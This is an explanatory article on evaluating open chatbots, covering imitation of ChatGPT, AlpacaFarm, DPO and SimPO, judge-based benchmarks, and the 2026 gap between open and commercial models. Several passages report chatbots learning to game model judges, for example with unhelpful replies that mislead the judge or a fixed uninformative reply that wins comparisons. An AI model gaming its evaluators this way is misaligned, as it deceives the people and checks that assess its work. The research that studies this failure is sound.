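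Wang and colleagues also found that the best open model in each test reached, on average, 87% of ChatGPT's performance and 73% of GPT-4's. No single model was best in every test, so a user would have had to switch models between tasks to reach even those averages.

### What style is worth, and what else imitation can pass on

These chatbots can be useful without knowing as much as ChatGPT. Unlike its base model, a fine-tuned chatbot keeps to the subject, does what the user asked and sets out its answer clearly. People often asked OpenAI's early models for open-ended writing and brainstorming, where much of a reply's value comes from being clear and well organised, so raters had some good reason to prefer such replies.

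Gudibande and colleagues accept much of this. They found that imitation improved instruction-following and made the models' output less toxic, because the models also learned from ChatGPT to decline doubtful requests. They add that a group with a base model as good as its rival's could copy the rival's behaviour without paying people to write examples. But they object to using imitation as a substitute for a better base model.

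Readers decide how far to trust an answer partly by its style. If a model sounds authoritative 98% of the time but has much less factual knowledge than ChatGPT, its tone misleads people who can't check the facts. This hardly matters for a birthday poem, but for a question about medicine or law, a hesitant answer might serve the user better than a polished one that wins the comparison.

Later research supports a weaker version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made it precise by measuring how much information a model needs to do a task well. For a task T and a target score δ, they define

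C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T, given a model with weights θ.

The program can contain training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that need a very long program without a trained model need only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked, which gives an upper limit. In tests on mathematics, translation and instruction-following, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks.

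Post-training still greatly shortened the programs needed to reach the best performance, which usually ran to megabytes or gigabytes for a base model. Lambert and other critics had objected that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more post-training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it adds only a format. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply in effect that an ability can be present in a base model and still take a lot of information to bring out. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate the superficial part of alignment from the rest, using tests of mathematics, safety, toxicity and truthfulness, and concluded that alignment is not entirely superficial.

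Style and ability have also become harder to separate. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which studies how to stop competitors from copying a model through its answers, reports that imitating even a teacher model's wording and layout significantly affects what the student model can do. This makes sense where the layout includes the steps of a calculation, since a model that writes out its working is more likely to reach the right result.

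Imitation can also pass on unintended traits. *Imprinting* (2026) trained student models using only correct task answers from teachers in a different model family. The teachers differed in how they weighed safety against practicality, and the students picked up these dispositions along with gains in ability. Checking the students' answers for accuracy would not have revealed the change in dispositions.

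## Comparisons with open models trained on preferences

The imitation models of early 2023 learned only from example answers, while ChatGPT had also learned from human preferences through RLHF. Developers of open models soon began training them on preferences too, often using a model judge's verdicts instead of people's. Comparing an open chatbot with a commercial one therefore no longer showed how much preference training helped. Training on model verdicts also created a new problem, because a chatbot could learn the preferences of the judge that would later score it.

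### AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether model judges could replace people in both training and evaluation. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 10,000 examples and had it write two answers to each of 10,000 further instructions. Crowd workers chose the better answer in each pair for $3,000. Thirteen simulated judges, made by giving different prompts to several OpenAI models, did the same job for about $60. The team reversed a quarter of the simulated verdicts at random to imitate human inconsistency.

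The team then used each set of verdicts to improve the fine-tuned model. One method was PPO, which was also used to train ChatGPT. Another left the model unchanged but had it write 1,024 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The table gives win rates against text-davinci-003 on the 805 instructions that AlpacaEval later adopted. The team did not train the base model or the two commercial models, so for these the columns differ only in who judged.

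| Model | Simulated judges for training and testing | People for training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, base model | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |

The models rank in nearly the same order in both columns of the full results, with a correlation of 0.98. A researcher could therefore use the simulated judges to find out which training method works best, then repeat that method with human verdicts.

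The simulated judges were much less reliable for measuring how good a particular model had become. They estimated the gain from PPO at ten points. When people assessed a PPO model trained on simulated verdicts, it won 43% of comparisons, against 44% for the fine-tuned model it started from. Each win rate has a standard error of a little under two points, so the one-point drop is within sampling error, but a ten-point gain would have been visible.

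The random reversals partly caused this. When the team trained a model on verdicts from a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt, its win rate with human raters was 50%, an improvement about half as large as the one from training on human verdicts. Training on a judge's verdicts can therefore improve a chatbot in ways people value, but the judge's own score doesn't show by how much.

Too much training also lowered the models' win rates, which rose and then fell as the models earned higher rewards. This happened with both human verdicts and the thirteen simulated judges. Win rates did not decline when the single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the training verdicts and the final scores, so a developer who relied on that prompt would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

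In the table, people gave the 7-billion-parameter PPO model a higher win rate than ChatGPT. Dubois and colleagues did not take this as reliable evidence of parity, because they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and both the people and the simulated judges preferred longer answers. On AlpacaEval, without the limit, ChatGPT won 89% of comparisons and the PPO model won 44%.

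### Direct preference optimisation

PPO requires a separate reward model and a chatbot that keeps writing new answers during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same goal without either. Their method, DPO, needs only a fixed collection of questions x, each with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Training minimises the loss

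L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry method. The constant β controls how strongly training discourages departures from the starting model.

The formula comes from the usual goal of RLHF, earning a high reward r without moving far from the starting model. The best solution is π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry method uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Training can then use the chatbot's own probabilities in place of a separate reward model.

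At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so the formula gives the preferred answer a 50% chance of winning and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer 20 times as likely and the rejected one 20 times less likely, the chance rises to 65% and the loss falls to 0.44. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the greatest influence on the next update.

DPO made preference training almost as simple as supervised fine-tuning, and it matched PPO's 46.8% win rate with AlpacaFarm's simulated judges. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), a later variant, drops DPO's frozen reference model and uses the average log probability per token as the reward, so an answer's length doesn't directly affect its reward. It also requires the preferred answer's reward to exceed the other's by a set margin.

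All these methods work the same way whether the preferences come from people or from a model. Many researchers used UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers rated by GPT-4. The largest open models are now also trained with reinforcement learning. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 after reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields.

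### Learning the judge's taste

A judge's score reflects the quality of an answer and the judge's own errors and preferences. Training a model for high scores reinforces whatever raises them, including features that do so only because of those errors and preferences. A similar judge will reward the same features again, so the apparent improvement is partly circular.

Suppose a chatbot writes 16 answers to each question and a judge picks the one it rates highest. Assume that the quality of the answers and the judge's errors each have a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors are independent of quality.

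| Who measures the improvement | Average gain over a typical answer |
|---|---|
| The judge that picked the answers | 2.5 |
| Another judge, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's | 1.9 |
| An evaluator with unrelated errors | 1.25 |

The true gain is 1.25. Switching to another judge removes only part of the exaggeration unless the two judges make unrelated mistakes, and judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. Human raters share some of the judges' preferences, so they are not a perfect check either.

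*Style Outweighs Substance* reports that at least one preference-training method beat the baseline on every factor measured, but that the effect was very small except on the model judge's score.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes a more controlled experiment. The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained chatbots to earn high scores from these smaller judges. When the smaller judges scored responses without reasoning first, they gave the chatbots higher and higher scores as training continued, while gpt-oss-120b began to give them lower ones.

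Chatbots trained with judges that reasoned before scoring also got high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but some had learned to write unhelpful replies that misled both gpt-oss-120b and the judge used in training. One of these chatbots, based on Llama 3.1 8B, won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard v2.0, more than much stronger commercial models did. The judge in that test was GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. A fixed, uninformative reply has also achieved high win rates on similar benchmarks.

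The two types of judge had performed much more similarly when the researchers tested them on a fixed set of answers. That test measures how often a judge errs on ordinary answers, but training pushes a chatbot towards the unusual answers on which the judge errs most.

### Small models that beat GPT-4 Turbo

Meng and colleagues trained two small open models that achieved win rates above 50% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, though GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge. During training, each model wrote up to five answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model chose the best and worst as a training pair. Because GPT-4 Turbo did not pick the pairs, the evaluation is less directly circular than it would be if the judge had also chosen the training data. The team also tested the models on school mathematics and general knowledge, which have checkable answers.

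| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | School mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 51.1% | 87.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, after SimPO | 72.4% | 88.0% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, after gentler SimPO | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, after SimPO as released | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Llama's win rate doubled while its mathematics score fell by 21 points. Training in smaller steps kept two thirds of the gain in win rate and almost all of the mathematics score, so most of the loss was avoidable. But a developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have chosen the version that was worse at mathematics. Gemma gained 21 points on AlpacaEval and stayed about the same on the other two tests.

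The researchers then entered the new Gemma in Chatbot Arena, where it ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original. This was the highest rank of any model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. People therefore preferred it too, so the AlpacaEval gain was not just an artefact of the judge.

The new Gemma's 72.4% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo did not make this 9-billion-parameter model the equal of the leading commercial systems. Claude 3 Opus had a length-controlled win rate of 40.5% on AlpacaEval, so the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the new Gemma would beat it 79% of the time. Yet visitors to Chatbot Arena ranked Claude 3 Opus 16th at about the same time, well above Gemma. Visitors ask different questions from those in AlpacaEval, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

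The original Gemma had already reached 51.1% while ranking only 36th, so SimPO was not the sole cause of the mismatch. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) found that judge-based benchmarks, especially AlpacaEval, generally followed Chatbot Arena's ranking less closely than their developers had reported. Across 23 models, the correlation for AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate was 0.75 or 0.93, depending on whether the researchers combined it with an instruction-following test, compared with 0.98 in 2024. Developers tuning their models to the benchmark or a different selection of models could have caused the decline.

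Researchers still use these tests to compare training methods. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) adjusted β during DPO training and raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B from 6.8% to 22.7%. SimPO reached 19.7%. Both methods raised the MT-Bench score from 6.3 to 6.9. The three-point lead on AlpacaEval may be real, but a difference like this needs a check by people or by tests with known answers.

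### What developers of open models report in 2026

Judge-based chat tests now appear mainly in reports on small models. *Ministral 3* (2026), from the French company Mistral, compares its chat models with open models of similar size on tests that include Arena-Hard and WildBench, another judge-scored test of open-ended requests. Its 14-billion-parameter model scores 55.1 on Arena-Hard, against 42.7 for Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, and 90.4 against 87.0 on a mathematics test. The report compares the versions that reason at length on mathematics, science and code.

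DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, still compares models' writing side by side. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company's V4-Pro won 66% of 527 comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro on writing reports in Chinese, lost 31% and tied 3%. Ties were much more common in an internal comparison with DeepSeek's previous model on 96 questions that asked for opinions and evaluations. V4-Pro won 30, lost 8 and tied 58, so its win rate is 31% if ties count as losses, 61% if each counts as half a win, and 79% if they are excluded.

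Claims to match commercial models now rest largely on difficult tasks with checkable results. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model completed 74.2% of the software tasks in Deep-SWE, compared with 74.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents working through a command line, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

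These are much stronger grounds for claiming parity than GPT-4's judgments of 80 answers, but they cover only the tasks tested. Developers also choose which tests to highlight. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compares its largest model with open and commercial rivals on many agent tests. The model comes close to GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 on one test of using software tools but is further behind in web browsing.

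### How far behind are open models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models lag behind commercial ones, using an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best commercial model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A commercial model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, lagged by 177 days.

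The lag has not shrunk steadily. It was 71 days when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. These figures count only publicly released models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring the gap over several years with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once open and closed models have both nearly mastered a test, their scores on it will be about equal, however large the gap on harder work.

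Human votes on ordinary chat show a small gap. In Arena's ratings for the week of November 16–22, reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527, and Kimi K3, an earlier version of Kimi, was 22nd with 1488. Under the Elo formula, Kimi K3 would win 44% of comparisons with Gemini 4 Carbon. The gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 depends heavily on the kind of work.

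| Measure | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on general chat, rating | 1482 | 1503 | 47% |
| Votes on front-end web development, rating | 1683 | 1824 | 31% |
| Agent sessions, net improvement over an average model | 3.9% | 27.4% | not applicable |

A visitor comparing chat replies from Kimi and Claude would choose Kimi almost half the time, but Claude has a large lead on longer tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro also did clearly better than K3 in agent sessions, but its chat rating was six points lower, which is within the margin of error. Good replies to everyday questions may now be so common that voters have little basis for choosing between them.

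The front-end gap has widened since the summer. In IT之家's list for early August, Kimi K3 was second, 29 points behind the leader. By late November, even the newer K3.1 Pro was 141 points behind.

An open model may also now be too large for an outsider to run. Vicuna had 13 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion and needs about 1.4 terabytes of storage even when compressed.

### From answers to completed tasks

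As chatbots have become agents, evaluation has moved from the text of a reply to the result of a task. As 问舟 explains, Arena's agent leaderboard uses signs of success or failure in real sessions instead of users' choices between two answers. These signs include a user confirming that the task is done, praising or correcting the agent, or a command producing an error. A method based on random assignment then estimates how much better or worse each model does than the average one.

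Kimi K3.1 Pro first scored 5.1%, based on more than 17,500 sessions, compared with 0.9% for K3. K3.1 Pro's score had fallen to 3.9% by late November, perhaps only because stronger models had joined and raised the average. This method measures more than the appeal of a single reply, but it still depends partly on users noticing mistakes, and a user may praise an analysis that contains a wrong figure.

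Pairwise comparison is still used. *DSArena* (2026) collected 2,038 human votes comparing data-analysis agents across 66 pairs of models. That is about 31 votes per pair, so the win rate between any two models has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, though ratings fitted to all the votes are more precise. Human votes are scarcer for agents than for chat because agents take minutes to produce work that a reader then has to study.

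Model judges may therefore still suit this work well. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared ways of predicting models' abilities when existing tests have become too easy. Pairwise judging had the lowest error in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. Its overall mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.01 when a judge scored each model's work separately. Its advantage over the baseline method was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, the two areas that involved agents.

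However, judges of agents have familiar limits. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes one team's entries in a contest for systems that research a topic and write a report. GPT-5.6 Luna compared six entries with the organisers' baseline on 119 topics. Four entries beat the baseline in 84% to 91% of comparisons, one in 11%, and one in none. The official results broadly confirmed which entries were strong and which were weak, but not their exact order. With 119 topics, the margin of error on the top four win rates is about six points, so even an unbiased judge could hardly have established their order.

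In *OSReward* (2026), 27 model judges assessed agents that operate a computer. The best judges agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.71, and judges from the same family agreed only slightly more than judges from different families. The judges had trouble with the same difficult runs, so adding a judge from another company would not reliably catch an agent that had failed its task.
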